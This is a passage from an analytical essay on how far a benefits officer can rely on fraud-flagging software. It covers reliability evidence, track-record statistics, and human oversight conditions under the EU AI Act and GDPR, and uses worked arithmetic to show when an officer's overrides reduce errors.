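- *Expert knowledge.* People who know benefits law can judge whether the software looks at the right things. Durán and Formanek consider this a rather weak source on its own, because an expert's view can be idiosyncratic.

Goldman's theory does not require anyone to show that a reliable process is reliable. Durán and Formanek add this requirement because scientists have to defend their methods. It starts a regress, since each defence relies on something else that may need defending, and they admit they cannot say where it ends. The office would soon face this regress, because it validates the software against old files that earlier officers decided, sometimes wrongly. If the software learned their mistakes, it will do very well on a test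 that contains the same mistakes.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and groups the evidence, which he calls *reliability indicators*, under three headings: technical performance, fit with established knowledge and practice, and acceptance by communities that have tested and debated the system. His example of bad indicators is Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software gave patients overdoses. An outsider could have learned without reading the code that the makers had not tested the software thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, the operators lacked training, and there was no backup mechanism to prevent a catastrophe.

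Durán's theory does not provide a reliability score. He says that no single indicator guarantees reliability and that the weight of each depends on the context, but he doesn't say how to resolve conflicts between them. If an algorithm has excellent test results but a panel of experts is worried about it, the office would have to use its own judgement. He also calls an algorithm reliable if its outputs are true "most of the time", which is far too low a standard for stopping someone's rent money. The office needs to set its own standard, based on how much harm an error would do.

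### The demand for transparency

The main rival view is that people should be able to see how a system works before they believe it. On this view, the officer is justified in accepting a flag if someone has shown her how the software arrived at it and she has reason to think the account is correct. Some programs are designed to provide such accounts. LIME, for example, builds a simpler model that approximates how a complicated one behaves on cases similar to the one being explained. If a medical system predicts that a patient has flu, LIME can show that sneezing and headache counted towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue counted against it.

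Durán objects that a person can know exactly which features produced a result and still have no reason to believe it. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang developed a neural network that sorted over 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal" by facial features such as the curve of the mouth. It achieved a very high score of 0.954 on a standard measure called AUC. Durán treats this as being right about 95% of the time, but strictly it means that the network would rank a random "criminal" photograph above a random "non-criminal" one 95.4% of the time. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, about what guessing would achieve, which suggested that the original result was not just an artefact of the method.

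The network's score does not justify concluding that a man is a criminal because of the shape of his mouth. Crime depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network had no connection to any accepted body of knowledge about them. Durán's theory can explain the failure, because the system does well on indicators of technical performance but very badly on indicators of fit with established knowledge. He thinks transparency cannot explain it, because it would only trace the score back to the functions that produced it.

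The example shows that accuracy in a test is not enough, but it is less convincing as an argument against transparency. Looking inside a system can give someone reason to abandon a belief, even if it may not be enough to justify one. Someone who learned that the network relied on the curve of people's mouths would have an excellent reason to reject it, and Durán concedes in a note that a defender of explanation methods could say something like this.

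Philosophers have had a similar argument about trust. *AI, Trust and Reliability* (Robertson, 2025) responds to an exchange between Baron and Fan. Baron claims that people can appropriately trust AI systems that nobody can explain, provided they have good evidence from past cases. Fan holds that such systems are not proper objects of trust because they are opaque. Robertson largely sides with Baron and thinks Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows.

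Baron's claim seems right about whether to expect a correct result. People took effective drugs long before anyone knew how they worked, and refusing them all would have been foolish. But induction assumes that the next case is like the earlier ones, and an explanation can help someone notice when it is not. If the officer knows that a flag depends on a bank record, she will be suspicious of the flag when the claimant has just changed banks. Knowing only that the software is usually right would give her no reason to treat this claimant differently.

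A claimant also needs to know the reason for her suspension to get a fair hearing, and a system's good record does not provide it. An office could therefore have enough evidence to rely on an opaque system for sorting the post and still be wrong to use it for suspensions.

### What a clean record leaves open

The track record is the easiest outside evidence to understand and to overrate. If the supplier reports that the software has handled 300 claims without a serious failure, its true rate of serious failure could still be one in a hundred claims.

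If the true rate of serious failure is *p*, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no serious failure in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a rate of 1%, the chance of no serious failure in 300 cases is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. Statisticians commonly rule out a rate at 95% confidence if it would produce a record this good less than 5% of the time. So 300 cases without a serious failure rule out rates above about 1%, but not lower ones. A system with a failure rate of 0.5% would have a 22% chance of producing the same record.

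A shortcut is to divide three by the number of clean cases, which gives 1% for 300 cases and 0.1% for 3,000. At 1,000 claims a week, a rate of 1% would mean 10 serious failures every week, so the benefits office would have good reason to ask for the longer record.

The calculation also assumes, generously, that the cases are independent and that somebody would have noticed a failure. If 200 of the 300 claims came from tenants of the same housing association, whose records are unusually tidy, they are much weaker evidence than 200 claims from all over the city. If the office learns of wrong suspensions only through complaints, and only half of the people affected complain, the same clean record is consistent with a failure rate of about 2%.

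A single figure for accuracy can also conceal who suffers the errors. Suppose the software is 95% accurate overall. Nine-tenths of claimants have a steady wage, and for them it is 97.8% accurate. The rest work different hours each week, and for them it is 70% accurate. The average is 0.9 × 97.8% + 0.1 × 70%, which comes to 95.0%. In a week of 1,000 claims, this is what the office would see if it counted the groups separately:

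| Claimants | Claims | Accuracy | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady wage | 900 | 97.8% | about 20 |
| Irregular hours | 100 | 70% | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | 95% | about 50 |

A tenth of the claimants receive three-fifths of the wrong decisions. An officer with only the overall figure would give every flag the same brief check, whereas with the table she could check most steady earners quickly and spend her time on the others.

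Finding such a group takes more data than most people expect. A random sample of 300 claims would include only about 30 from people with irregular hours. Even if the software got all 30 right, the office could rule out only error rates above roughly 10% for that group. Sampling the group more heavily would help, but the office would first have to think of looking at working hours.

Records also go out of date. If a large employer in the city moves its staff to variable shifts, the share of claimants with irregular hours might double to 20%. The software would then make about 78 wrong decisions a week instead of 50, even though neither the software nor its accuracy for each group had changed. Accuracy within a group can also change, such as when a payroll company adopts a new file format.

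Moving a system to a new place can have the same effect. Durán describes Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It was apparently a success in the United States, although he notes reports that many of IBM's claims were exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs came close to the local clinicians' best diagnosis. This disagreement does not prove that the system was wrong, since the clinicians' patients, treatments and habits may differ from American ones. But a hospital in Copenhagen could not assume that the system would perform as well there as it had in the United States, and the same applies to a benefits office that buys software from another city.

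Finally, a system's record depends on how often it must succeed before someone says it "can" do a task. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, reports a *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a system completes half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and it has described its later figures, from June, as not robust.

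Sixteen hours is a remarkable length, but few people would hand over two days' work with only an even chance of success. The length at which a system succeeds four times in five must be shorter. As a rough illustration, suppose that a system has a horizon of exactly 16 hours and the same risk of failure in every hour of work. It would succeed four times in five on tasks of about five hours, and 99 times in 100 on tasks of about 14 minutes. Real tasks do not spread their risks so evenly, so these are not estimates for Claude Mythos Preview, but they show how quickly the length of task a system can handle falls as the required reliability rises.

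### Counting the officer in

All these figures describe the software alone, but a claimant deals with the software and the officer together. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) propose judging how reliable the two are together. On their view, a patient or claimant is justified in accepting a joint result if it comes from a reliable interaction between human and machine.

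One indicator of this is *complementarity*, which is what the Dagstuhl group called synergy. In symbols, a human and a machine achieve it on a set of cases if:

L(team) < min{L(human), L(machine)}

Here L is the average loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the truth. If the pair has achieved this repeatedly, that is evidence that the officer and the software correct some of each other's mistakes.

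Ferrario and colleagues stress that complementarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. It is not necessary because an officer who always accepted the results of perfect software would be part of a perfectly reliable process without improving on the software. It is not sufficient because it only means that the officer and the software do better together than either does alone. If the officer is right 60% of the time, the software 65%, and the two together 70%, they achieve complementarity but still get three claims in ten wrong.

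A better combined result can also hide harm to a group, as overall accuracy can. Suppose the software makes 20 wrong decisions about steady earners and 30 about people with irregular hours, while the officer alone would make 80 in total. Together they make 40, fewer than either would alone. But if five of these concern steady earners and 35 concern people with irregular hours, the officer has increased the errors for the group that already had more of them. Ferrario and colleagues therefore want results for each relevant group as well as the total.

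They would give more weight to complementarity that is large and stable over time and takes little effort to achieve. If the officer achieves a small gain only by concentrating intensely on every file, the arrangement shifts the burden onto her and may not last. They also want evidence about training, the effects of the supplier's software updates, and whether the task is well defined.

The proposal is sensible, mainly because it directs attention to the process that claimants actually face. The results may often be discouraging, however. Ferrario and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of more than 100 studies, in which human-machine teams did worse on average at prediction tasks than the better of the human or the machine alone. The proposal also does not help the officer with the case in front of her, because complementarity is measured on past cases whose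 right answers are now known, and she does not yet know the right answer to this one.

### A reliable system with a bad objective

The version of the software set to save as much money as possible, which starts with the incomplete files of people unlikely to appeal, could pass all of these tests. Its supplier could truthfully report that 99% of the flagged files lack a form, that the figure is the same for every group, and that it has held for years.

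One could argue that nobody should ask more of a machine than this. When we trust something, we trust it to do a particular task, and the software does what the office set it to do. On this view, the people who chose the objective are at fault. Blaming the software is the mistake Ryan warns against, because it lets the office apologise for its system and keep its policy.

The argument is right about who is to blame, but it shows only that the office can rely on the software for the office's purpose. The claimants are vulnerable too, and they did not choose that purpose. More reliable software is worse for those least able to resist, because less reliable software would pick out fewer of them.

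The software leaves a man alone because he has a good legal adviser and his appeal would cost money. He may receive every payment on time for ten years and think the system excellent, but if his adviser retires, those ten years give him no reason to expect the next payment. Similarly, the good conduct of Potter's sexist employer gives his staff no reason to expect more of it once the sanctions have gone.

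A defender of computational reliabilism could reply that the software is not reliable at the right task. Ferrario and colleagues include among their indicators whether a system's target is appropriate and whether its definition is fair. This reply works well against the network that classified faces, which separated two sets of photographs well but was useless for identifying criminals. It would also work if the office claimed that its software found people who were not entitled to benefits. But the office claims only that the software finds incomplete files, and the files it finds are incomplete.

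The defender could restate the task as "apply the rules fairly to everyone", which the software plainly fails to do. This gives the right answer, but somebody had to decide what was fair before anyone could measure whether the software achieved it, and error rates cannot show what is fair. So either reliability is defined narrowly and is not enough for ethical trust, or it is defined broadly and already includes an ethical judgement about the objective.

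Simion and Kelp's theory has a similar difficulty. They can condemn a diagnostic system that misses tumours, because such systems have stayed in use by finding them. But if offices have kept buying benefits software because it saves them money, saving money would be part of its etiological function, and software that did so by targeting frightened people could count as trustworthy. Simion and Kelp do say that AI should be just, but only insofar as justice belongs to its proper functioning. They could answer that the software's function is to help claimants, or to pay the right people. To defend this they would need to say whose benefit counts, which they cannot work out from the history of what offices bought.

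Zanotti and colleagues address this case most directly, because they hold that a system must be fair as well as reliable to deserve trust. But they do not say how to decide what is fair, and a checklist could easily miss this case. The error rate is the same for every group the supplier has tested, and most tests for discrimination would not include "people who are unlikely to appeal" as a category.

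Reliability is still necessary, because a generous office with erratic software would also leave people without rent money. But the officer has to judge separately how far she can depend on a flag for its stated task and whether the office should be pursuing that task in this way. Strong evidence that the flag is reliable is no evidence that the office's approach is right, although it may give her time to look into that. If she knows that 99 in 100 of the flagged files lack a form, she can spend the morning finding out whose files they are instead of searching for the forms.

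## Appointing an overseer who can really override

Suppose the officer finds a flag that is plainly wrong. The software has matched a claimant to the wages of another man with the same name and marked the claimant's rent money for suspension. Whether she can protect him depends on the powers and working conditions the office gave her when it appointed her.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions that an effective overseer must meet. She needs *causal power*, the ability to change what happens, and *epistemic access*, enough knowledge of the situation to act well. She also needs *self-control*, the ability to choose a course of action and carry it out, and *fitting intentions*, meaning that she is trying to do what the role is for. She needs all four because even a keen, well-informed officer cannot protect anyone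 without a working override.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much of each condition is enough. A factory robot may need a stop button, while the overseer of a tool that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard the ranking and report problems to the supplier. This flexibility is reasonable, but it lets any office claim that its overseer knows "enough". The conditions are therefore more useful for finding out why an arrangement fails than for certifying that it works.

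### Causal power

The officer must be able to change what happens to the payment, and changing the flag on her screen may not do that. Suppose the software flags 80 files at noon on Monday and the office sends its payment instructions to the bank at six. At half an hour per file, she can review 12 before the deadline. She can still override the other 68 flags afterwards, but that only restarts the payments the following week, when the rent is already late.

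Sterz and colleagues use the term *pseudo-option* for an option that only seems to make a difference, such as pressing a broken stop button or intervening in a workplace where everyone ignores the overseer. They distinguish pseudo-options from options that are real but unattractive, such as halting a whole production line.

The office could fix the problem by delaying every suspension until the officer has decided, or by producing the flags a week earlier, which would give her 40 hours for 80 files. Either way, some people who are not entitled to the money will receive it for another week.

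A button that works in time is not enough if the officer's superiors don't want her to use it. The EDPS's list of twelve false assumptions about human oversight includes the assumptions that overseers have the authority to decide and that they have suitable means of overriding the system. Both proved false in Poland, where public employment services used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could formally change the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines on when to override, and the system presented its results in a way that made them hard to assess. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

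Even without a ban, an overseer may hesitate to override the system because she fears the consequences if it turns out to be right. If the officer cancels a suspension and the claimant was cheating, the file shows her name next to the mistake, but if she confirms a wrong suspension, she can say she followed the software. An office that wants her to use her authority should therefore promise in writing not to punish reasonable overrides that prove mistaken, and keep that promise.

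### Epistemic access

Suppose the officer's screen shows only a risk score of 0.83. She can't tell that the wages belong to somebody else, because she can't see the payroll record the score came from. If the record were on the screen, she might notice at once that the date of birth was wrong.

She also needs to know what her override will do. If it cancels this week's suspension but leaves the payroll record attached to the claim, the software will flag the same man again next week. To protect him, she must also get the record corrected, and someone must have told her how.

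Overseers need training, but offices sometimes neglect it. The EDPS describes EPV-R, a tool the Basque Country's judicial system has used since 2010 to estimate the risk of severe violence by a partner. Judges and police officers reportedly often lacked the training to interpret its scores, and in some cases people followed its recommendations without questioning them.

An explanation from the software may help, but it can also make matters worse. In a 2021 experiment that the EDPS cites, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, some with a machine's recommendations. When a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easy-to-understand explanation, the clinicians chose significantly less accurately. In the benefits office, "undeclared wages found" is similarly easy to understand but leaves out the one fact that would show the officer the mistake, so she would be better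 off with the record itself.

### Self-control

Self-control depends on the job as well as on a person's character. Sterz and colleagues give the example of monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles, which may be so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Lack of sleep can have the same effect.

A quota can also prevent an overseer from carrying out the review she has decided on. Suppose the office requires the officer to close 40 flagged files a day, which leaves her 12 minutes for each. On Monday she decides to telephone every claimant before confirming a suspension. The calls take 20 minutes each, so by the afternoon she is far behind, and by Wednesday she has stopped making them. She has a working override and may know exactly what a good review would involve, but the quota doesn't leave her enough time to do one.

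One could classify the quota differently. Sterz and colleagues discuss time pressure mainly as a threat to knowledge and, in extreme cases, to causal power. The EDPS uses a similar case, the Australian scheme Robodebt, to illustrate bad intentions. Between 2016 and 2019, Robodebt compared the income welfare recipients had reported with tax records, and often sent debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but performance targets rewarded quantity over accuracy, and many processed them without proper review.

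Both descriptions can be right, because a quota may change people over time. In her first month, the officer wants to check each file but can't. After a year, she may think her job is to clear the queue. Training her to be more careful would not help in either case while the quota remains.

### Fitting intentions

An overseer with fitting intentions tries to reduce the system's risks while giving suitable weight to other interests. The obvious failure is malice. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. His causal power, knowledge and self-control make him more dangerous.

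More often, an office gives decent people a reason not to look for errors. Suppose the officer can confirm a suspension with one click but must write a report to her manager whenever she cancels one. If each report takes 40 minutes and 20 of the week's 80 suspensions are wrong, correcting them all would take more than 13 hours, a third of her working week. Sterz and colleagues expect that overseers who have to report an override may not override when they think they lack a good explanation for it. The officer may therefore cancel the suspension of the woman who missed her interviews while in hospital, because she has a letter to prove it, but not that of a claimant whose story sounds true but who has no proof.

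Having to justify a decision can also make people more attentive, so the office shouldn't simply abolish the reports. It could ask for two sentences of reasons on every file, whichever way the officer decides. Confirming would then take as much effort as cancelling, and the office would have a record of the reasons for both.

The officer may also have duties that conflict with her oversight role. If she is responsible for the office's savings target, each suspension she cancels counts against her. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions. Participants were no more likely to follow recommendations from a fair system than from an unfair one, and they tended to put their company's interests above fairness, even when nobody had stated those interests. It would therefore be unwise to rely on a fair-minded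 officer without changing her incentives.

Fitting intentions do not have to be noble. An officer who tries hard to find wrong suspensions only because she wants a promotion still has the intention the role requires. But the office should expect her to stop if promotions start going to people who confirm suspensions quickly.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act treats software that public authorities use to decide who is entitled to benefits as *high-risk*, which brings Articles 14 and 26 into play. Article 14 concerns the *provider*, the organisation that builds the system. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and Article 14(4) lists five things that the overseer must be able to do. Sterz and colleagues compare these with their own conditions:

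| Article 14(4) | The overseer must be able to | Related conditions |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Epistemic access |
| (b) | Remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for contrary evidence | Epistemic access, self-control |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Epistemic access |
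| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Causal power, self-control |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Causal power, self-control |

These abilities are required only "as appropriate and proportionate", so not every system needs all of them in full. The list does not mention the system's inputs, although the officer who sees only a score can interpret it perfectly and still not know whose wages it is based on. The list also has no direct equivalent of fitting intentions, because the law governs what people do and not what they are trying to achieve.

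Article 26(2) requires the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 26 also requires the deployer to monitor the system and suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a serious enough risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, observes that Article 14 requires a human to be able to override, not to be present. Bauer runs a compliance firm and has an interest in the subject, but this is a fair reading of the text. On this reading, the two duties have to work together, because the office can set a quota that makes even a supplier's excellent override button useless. An officer with 12 minutes a file arguably lacks the "necessary support", but Article 26(2) does not mention time, so the office could dispute this.

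### When the duties begin

The benefits office does not have to comply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force in July 2026, postponed Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording. They will apply to stand-alone systems, including those that control access to essential services, from 2 December 2027, and to systems built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The stated reasons for the delay are that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. For some products, such as medical devices, the Commission may limit the duties in Article 14 where other EU law protects people at least as well.

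Older systems may be exempt for longer. If the supplier lawfully sold at least one copy before the deadline, it may keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. An office could therefore buy software in 2028 with an override that was not designed to meet Article 14. However, the Act's original text requires public authorities' systems to comply by August 2030, whatever their age.

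The same amendment weakened a more general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Now they must take measures to support it, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Article 26(2) still requires overseers of high-risk systems to be competent.

In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. They are not binding, and they concern classification more than the design of oversight. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the draft says that human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, because it does not change what the system is for. A company therefore could not avoid the classification by adding an overseer. The Act does exempt some systems that only do supporting work, such as detecting duplicate files. But *The EU's New "High-Risk AI" Rulebook*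 (Popescu, 2026) explains that a company can't claim this exemption just by calling its system "assistive", because the exemption depends on how people make the decisions in practice.

Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details. A provider that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. When Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) appeared in May, draft standards on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management were open for comment, and most of the others were still in preparation. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), from November, shows that how the standards are developed has also become a concern.

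Sterz and colleagues point out that even with a finished standard, a court could still have to decide whether a particular arrangement was effective, and that a standard built on such vague wording might not hold up in court. An office that waits for the standards before giving its officer more time therefore takes a risk, and it leaves claimants unprotected in the meantime.

### When human involvement counts under the GDPR

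Another European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right, set out in Article 22, does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Article 22 covers programs that follow hand-written rules as well as those that learn from data.

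Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives organisations a reason to add a human. Involving an officer can take a decision outside Article 22, although the software remains high-risk under the AI Act. If any involvement were enough, the office could avoid the rule by having someone click "confirm". Guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 therefore require more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

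The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman refused a loan asked it about her score, and SCHUFA would not reveal how it weighed her information. It argued that it only supplied scores and that the lenders made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to grant a contract. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, there would be a gap in the protection, because only the lender would count as having made a decision, and it would not know how the score worked.

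The benefits office could be in the lender's position if it bought fraud scores from another agency and suspended almost everyone above a certain score. Having an officer at the end of the process would not necessarily change that. But the judgment does not set a rate of agreement above which human involvement stops counting, and it would be a mistake to invent one. If 95% of the flags are right, a careful officer should confirm about 95% of them. It is more useful to ask whether she would have noticed the other 5% and could have overridden them.

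The Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked more closely at what reviewers actually do in its April 2023 rulings on ride-hailing drivers. Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud and said that specialist employees had reviewed the cases. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that Uber had not shown the human involvement to be much more than symbolic. Uber had not heard the drivers' side before it acted or made clear what qualifications the reviewers had. In companion rulings, the court ordered Uber and its competitor Ola to tell drivers more about the automated decisions that affected them.

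The Amsterdam ruling also matters to an honest office, because it shows that an employer may have to prove that its reviewers actually review decisions. A job description would be weak evidence. The officer's notes, the records she consulted, and examples of suspensions she cancelled would be more convincing.

California defines human involvement more precisely. Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations, a human counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the system's output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Businesses must follow these rules from January 2027 for significant decisions such as hiring and lending, but the rules would not cover a public benefits office, which is not a business.

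The second condition improves on Article 14(4), because an officer who sees only a score cannot analyse the other relevant information. But the definition does not cover quotas or penalties. A lender could satisfy it on paper by appointing a trained employee with full authority, even if she loses her bonus whenever she disagrees with the software. The Californian rules also share a weakness with the GDPR, because a business that shows sufficient human involvement escapes the duties that apply to automated decisions.

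### Having someone to do the work

The law gives the overseer a way to stop the machine, but somebody must then be able to do the machine's work, and neither Article 14(4) nor Article 26(2) specifies who. Article 14(4)(e) requires the system to halt in a "safe state", and what is safe depends on the task.

In the benefits office, a safe state might be that everyone continues to be paid until a person has reviewed their claim. This protects claimants, but the cost grows each week. If 60 of the 80 weekly suspensions would have been right and each claimant receives €200 a week, the office overpays €12,000 in the first week. In the second week another 60 people join them, and the office overpays €24,000. After four weeks the total is €120,000, and the manager will be under pressure to switch the software back on even if nobody has repaired it.

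To replace the software completely, the office would need people to review 1,000 claims a week. At 15 minutes each, that is 250 hours of work, enough for more than six full-time officers. Its one officer could review 160. If she picked them at random, she would find only about ten of the 60 people who should not be receiving money.

Some systems cannot be stopped safely. If the same software also calculated the first payment for new claimants, stopping it would leave them with nothing. The officer might reasonably decide that faulty software was better than none, and so never use the stop button.

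The pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, had to take over when the automation failed. The EDPS attributes their inability to respond partly to their poor understanding of the automated systems and their reliance on them, which left them ill-equipped to fly the plane by hand. Office staff have more time than pilots, but they can lose their skills in the same way, and an office can also lose its skilled staff. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, claims that companies have dismissed experienced staff to pay for AI and are now hiring some of them back as contractors to supervise it. This opinion piece doesn't show how common the practice is, but an office that planned to do without its experienced officers would also need people like them to supervise its AI.

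Bauer points out that a system's output does not show whether a person could still step in, and that this ability decays precisely when the system works well. An inspector can check that the office has appointed and trained an overseer, but this does not prove that the overseer could still decide a difficult claim unaided.

The office can make a fallback easier to manage by stopping only part of the system. If one payroll company's data is faulty, the officer should be able to switch off the flags that depend on it and leave the rest running. If those flags make up 16 of the weekly 80, she could review the affected claims herself in eight hours. For a complete stop, the office could borrow trained staff from other departments and agree in advance which claims they would take first. It should test this arrangement in an ordinary week, since the borrowed staff may lack passwords for the payment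 system.

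## Deciding when to override

An officer with real authority, enough time and the right records can still make matters worse, because some of her overrides will be wrong. When a flag looks mistaken, she has a few minutes to decide whether to override it, and she learns weeks later, if at all, whether she was right. Some arithmetic shows when she should act on her suspicion.

### When overrides reduce errors

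The arithmetic is easiest for a two-way decision, such as whether to suspend a payment. One choice is right and the other is wrong, so every override either corrects an error (a *corrective override*) or creates one (a *mistaken override*).

Three rates determine the result:

- *e*, the machine's error rate, is the share of its decisions that are wrong.
- *h*, the overseer's *hit rate*, is the share of the wrong decisions that she overrides.
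- *f*, her *false-alarm rate*, is the share of the right decisions that she overrides.

After her review, the errors she missed make up *e*(1 − *h*) of all decisions, and the errors she introduced make up (1 − *e*)*f*. The new error rate is therefore:

e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

Without her it would be *e*. She reduces errors if the new rate is lower, which means that (1 − *e*)*f* must be smaller than *eh*. In other words, her corrective overrides must outnumber her mistaken ones. Dividing both sides by *e* and *f* gives the condition in a more useful form:

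h/f > (1 − e)/e

The right-hand side is the number of right decisions the machine makes for each wrong one. If the software is wrong 10% of the time, this number is nine, so the officer must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong decision as a right one.

Suppose she overrides 60% of the wrong decisions and 5% of the right ones. In a week of 1,000 claims, her effect depends on how good the software is:

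| Software's error rate | Wrong decisions before review | Errors she corrects | Errors she adds | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 60 | 45 | 85 |
| 2% | 20 | 12 | 49 | 57 |

She is equally skilled in both weeks. Her hit rate is 12 times her false-alarm rate, which is above the ratio of nine she needs with the worse software but far below the 49 she needs with the better one, because better software leaves her fewer errors to catch and more right decisions to override by mistake. She breaks even at an error rate of about 7.7%, so a software update could make her overrides add more errors than they remove, even if she worked exactly as before. At an error rate of 2%, even an officer who caught all 20 errors would have to override fewer than 20 of the 980 right decisions to reduce the total number of errors.

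The condition is too generous when there are more than two possible answers. If the software calculates a claimant's rent support, the officer may notice that the amount is wrong but replace it with another wrong amount.

### When one mistake is worse than another

Counting errors gives the same weight to a family losing its rent money as to a family receiving a little too much. Suppose instead that an uncorrected machine error does ten times the harm of a mistaken override. With the better software, the 20 errors would do 200 units of harm if nobody reviewed them. After the officer's review, the eight errors she missed do 80 units and her 49 mistaken overrides do 49, for a total of 129. Her review therefore reduces the harm by about a third, even though it nearly triples the number of errors.

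If an uncorrected error does *k* times the harm of a mistaken override, the condition becomes:

h/f > (1 − e)/(ke)

If *k* is ten, the ratio she needs falls from 49 to 4.9. The same reasoning applies to the officer who telephoned 80 claimants and cancelled 12 wrongful suspensions and 18 correct ones. She increased the number of errors but reduced the harm if a wrongful suspension is more than one and a half times as bad as a wrongful payment.

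For a single file, if a wrongful suspension is *k* times as bad as an overpayment, she should override when the chance that the decision is wrong is greater than 1/(1 + *k*). If both mistakes are equally bad, she should override only when the decision is more likely wrong than right. If a wrongful suspension is ten times as bad, a chance of one in eleven, or about 9%, is enough, so she should cancel some suspensions that she thinks are probably right.

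The balance reverses when the software has left a claim in payment. A mistaken override would then wrongly suspend the claim, so she should stop the money only if she is more than 91% sure that the software was wrong. "Override when in doubt" is therefore good advice for the software's suspensions but not for its decisions to keep paying.

The ratio of ten is only an assumption, and whoever chooses the real one makes a value judgement about whose losses matter. The choice can also have consequences the office doesn't expect. If 20 of the week's 80 flags are wrong, each flag has a 25% chance of being wrong before anyone opens the file. An office that accepted a ratio of ten could not suspend anyone because of a flag alone. It would need further evidence against the claimant each time, and the officer would have to look for that evidence as well as for mistakes.

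### Skill and willingness to act

Telling the officer to be bolder would raise her hit rate, but also her false-alarm rate. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) explains this with *signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from background noise. The theory separates *sensitivity*, which is how well a person can detect errors, from *response bias*, which is how readily she reports an error once she has some evidence of one. An override rate mixes the two.

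The officer overrides the software when the amount of evidence against its decision passes some threshold. There is usually more evidence against a wrong decision than a right one, but not always, because an honest claimant may have no documents and a dishonest one may have plenty. If she lowers the threshold, she catches more errors but also overturns more correct decisions. She can do better on both only by improving her sensitivity, which is her ability to tell wrong decisions from right ones.

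A standard simplification assumes that the evidence follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong decisions. Under this model, an officer who catches 60% of errors at a false-alarm rate of 5% could apply a much stricter threshold with the same skill and catch 13.5% at a false-alarm rate of 0.14%. With software that is wrong 2% of the time, she would override about four decisions a week instead of 61. She would correct roughly three errors and add one, leaving about 19 wrong decisions a week instead of 57. This is the best she can do if all errors are equally bad, and it is barely better than leaving the software alone. If missing an error is ten times as bad as overriding a correct decision, her original threshold is close to ideal.

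Low sensitivity and reluctance to override need different remedies. Sensitivity depends on whether the officer can find the relevant clues, and Gaube and colleagues list obstacles including a badly designed interface, too little time, and poor attention, motivation or training. An officer who must write a report for every cancelled suspension may see the errors well but have a high threshold for acting on them, in which case more training would not help her. Both problems produce few overrides, so the office can't tell which one it has by counting overrides.

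Langer and colleagues extend the theory to unfair decisions, which is harder because somebody must first choose a standard of fairness. If the software flags immigrants twice as often as other claimants, an officer who thinks fairness means equal rates of flagging has found an error. An equally observant colleague who thinks it means equal rates of wrongful flagging would still need to know how many of the flags were wrong.

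### Why disagreement is a poor reason to override

It is natural for the officer to override the software whenever she would have decided differently. Suppose she decides all 1,000 claims herself before she sees the software's answers. The software is right 90% of the time and she is right 80% of the time, like the doctors who checked DocBot. If their mistakes are independent, the claims divide as follows:

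| | Officer right | Officer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Software right** | 720 | 180 |
| **Software wrong** | 80 | 20 |

They disagree about 260 claims, and the software is right about 180 of them, or 69%.

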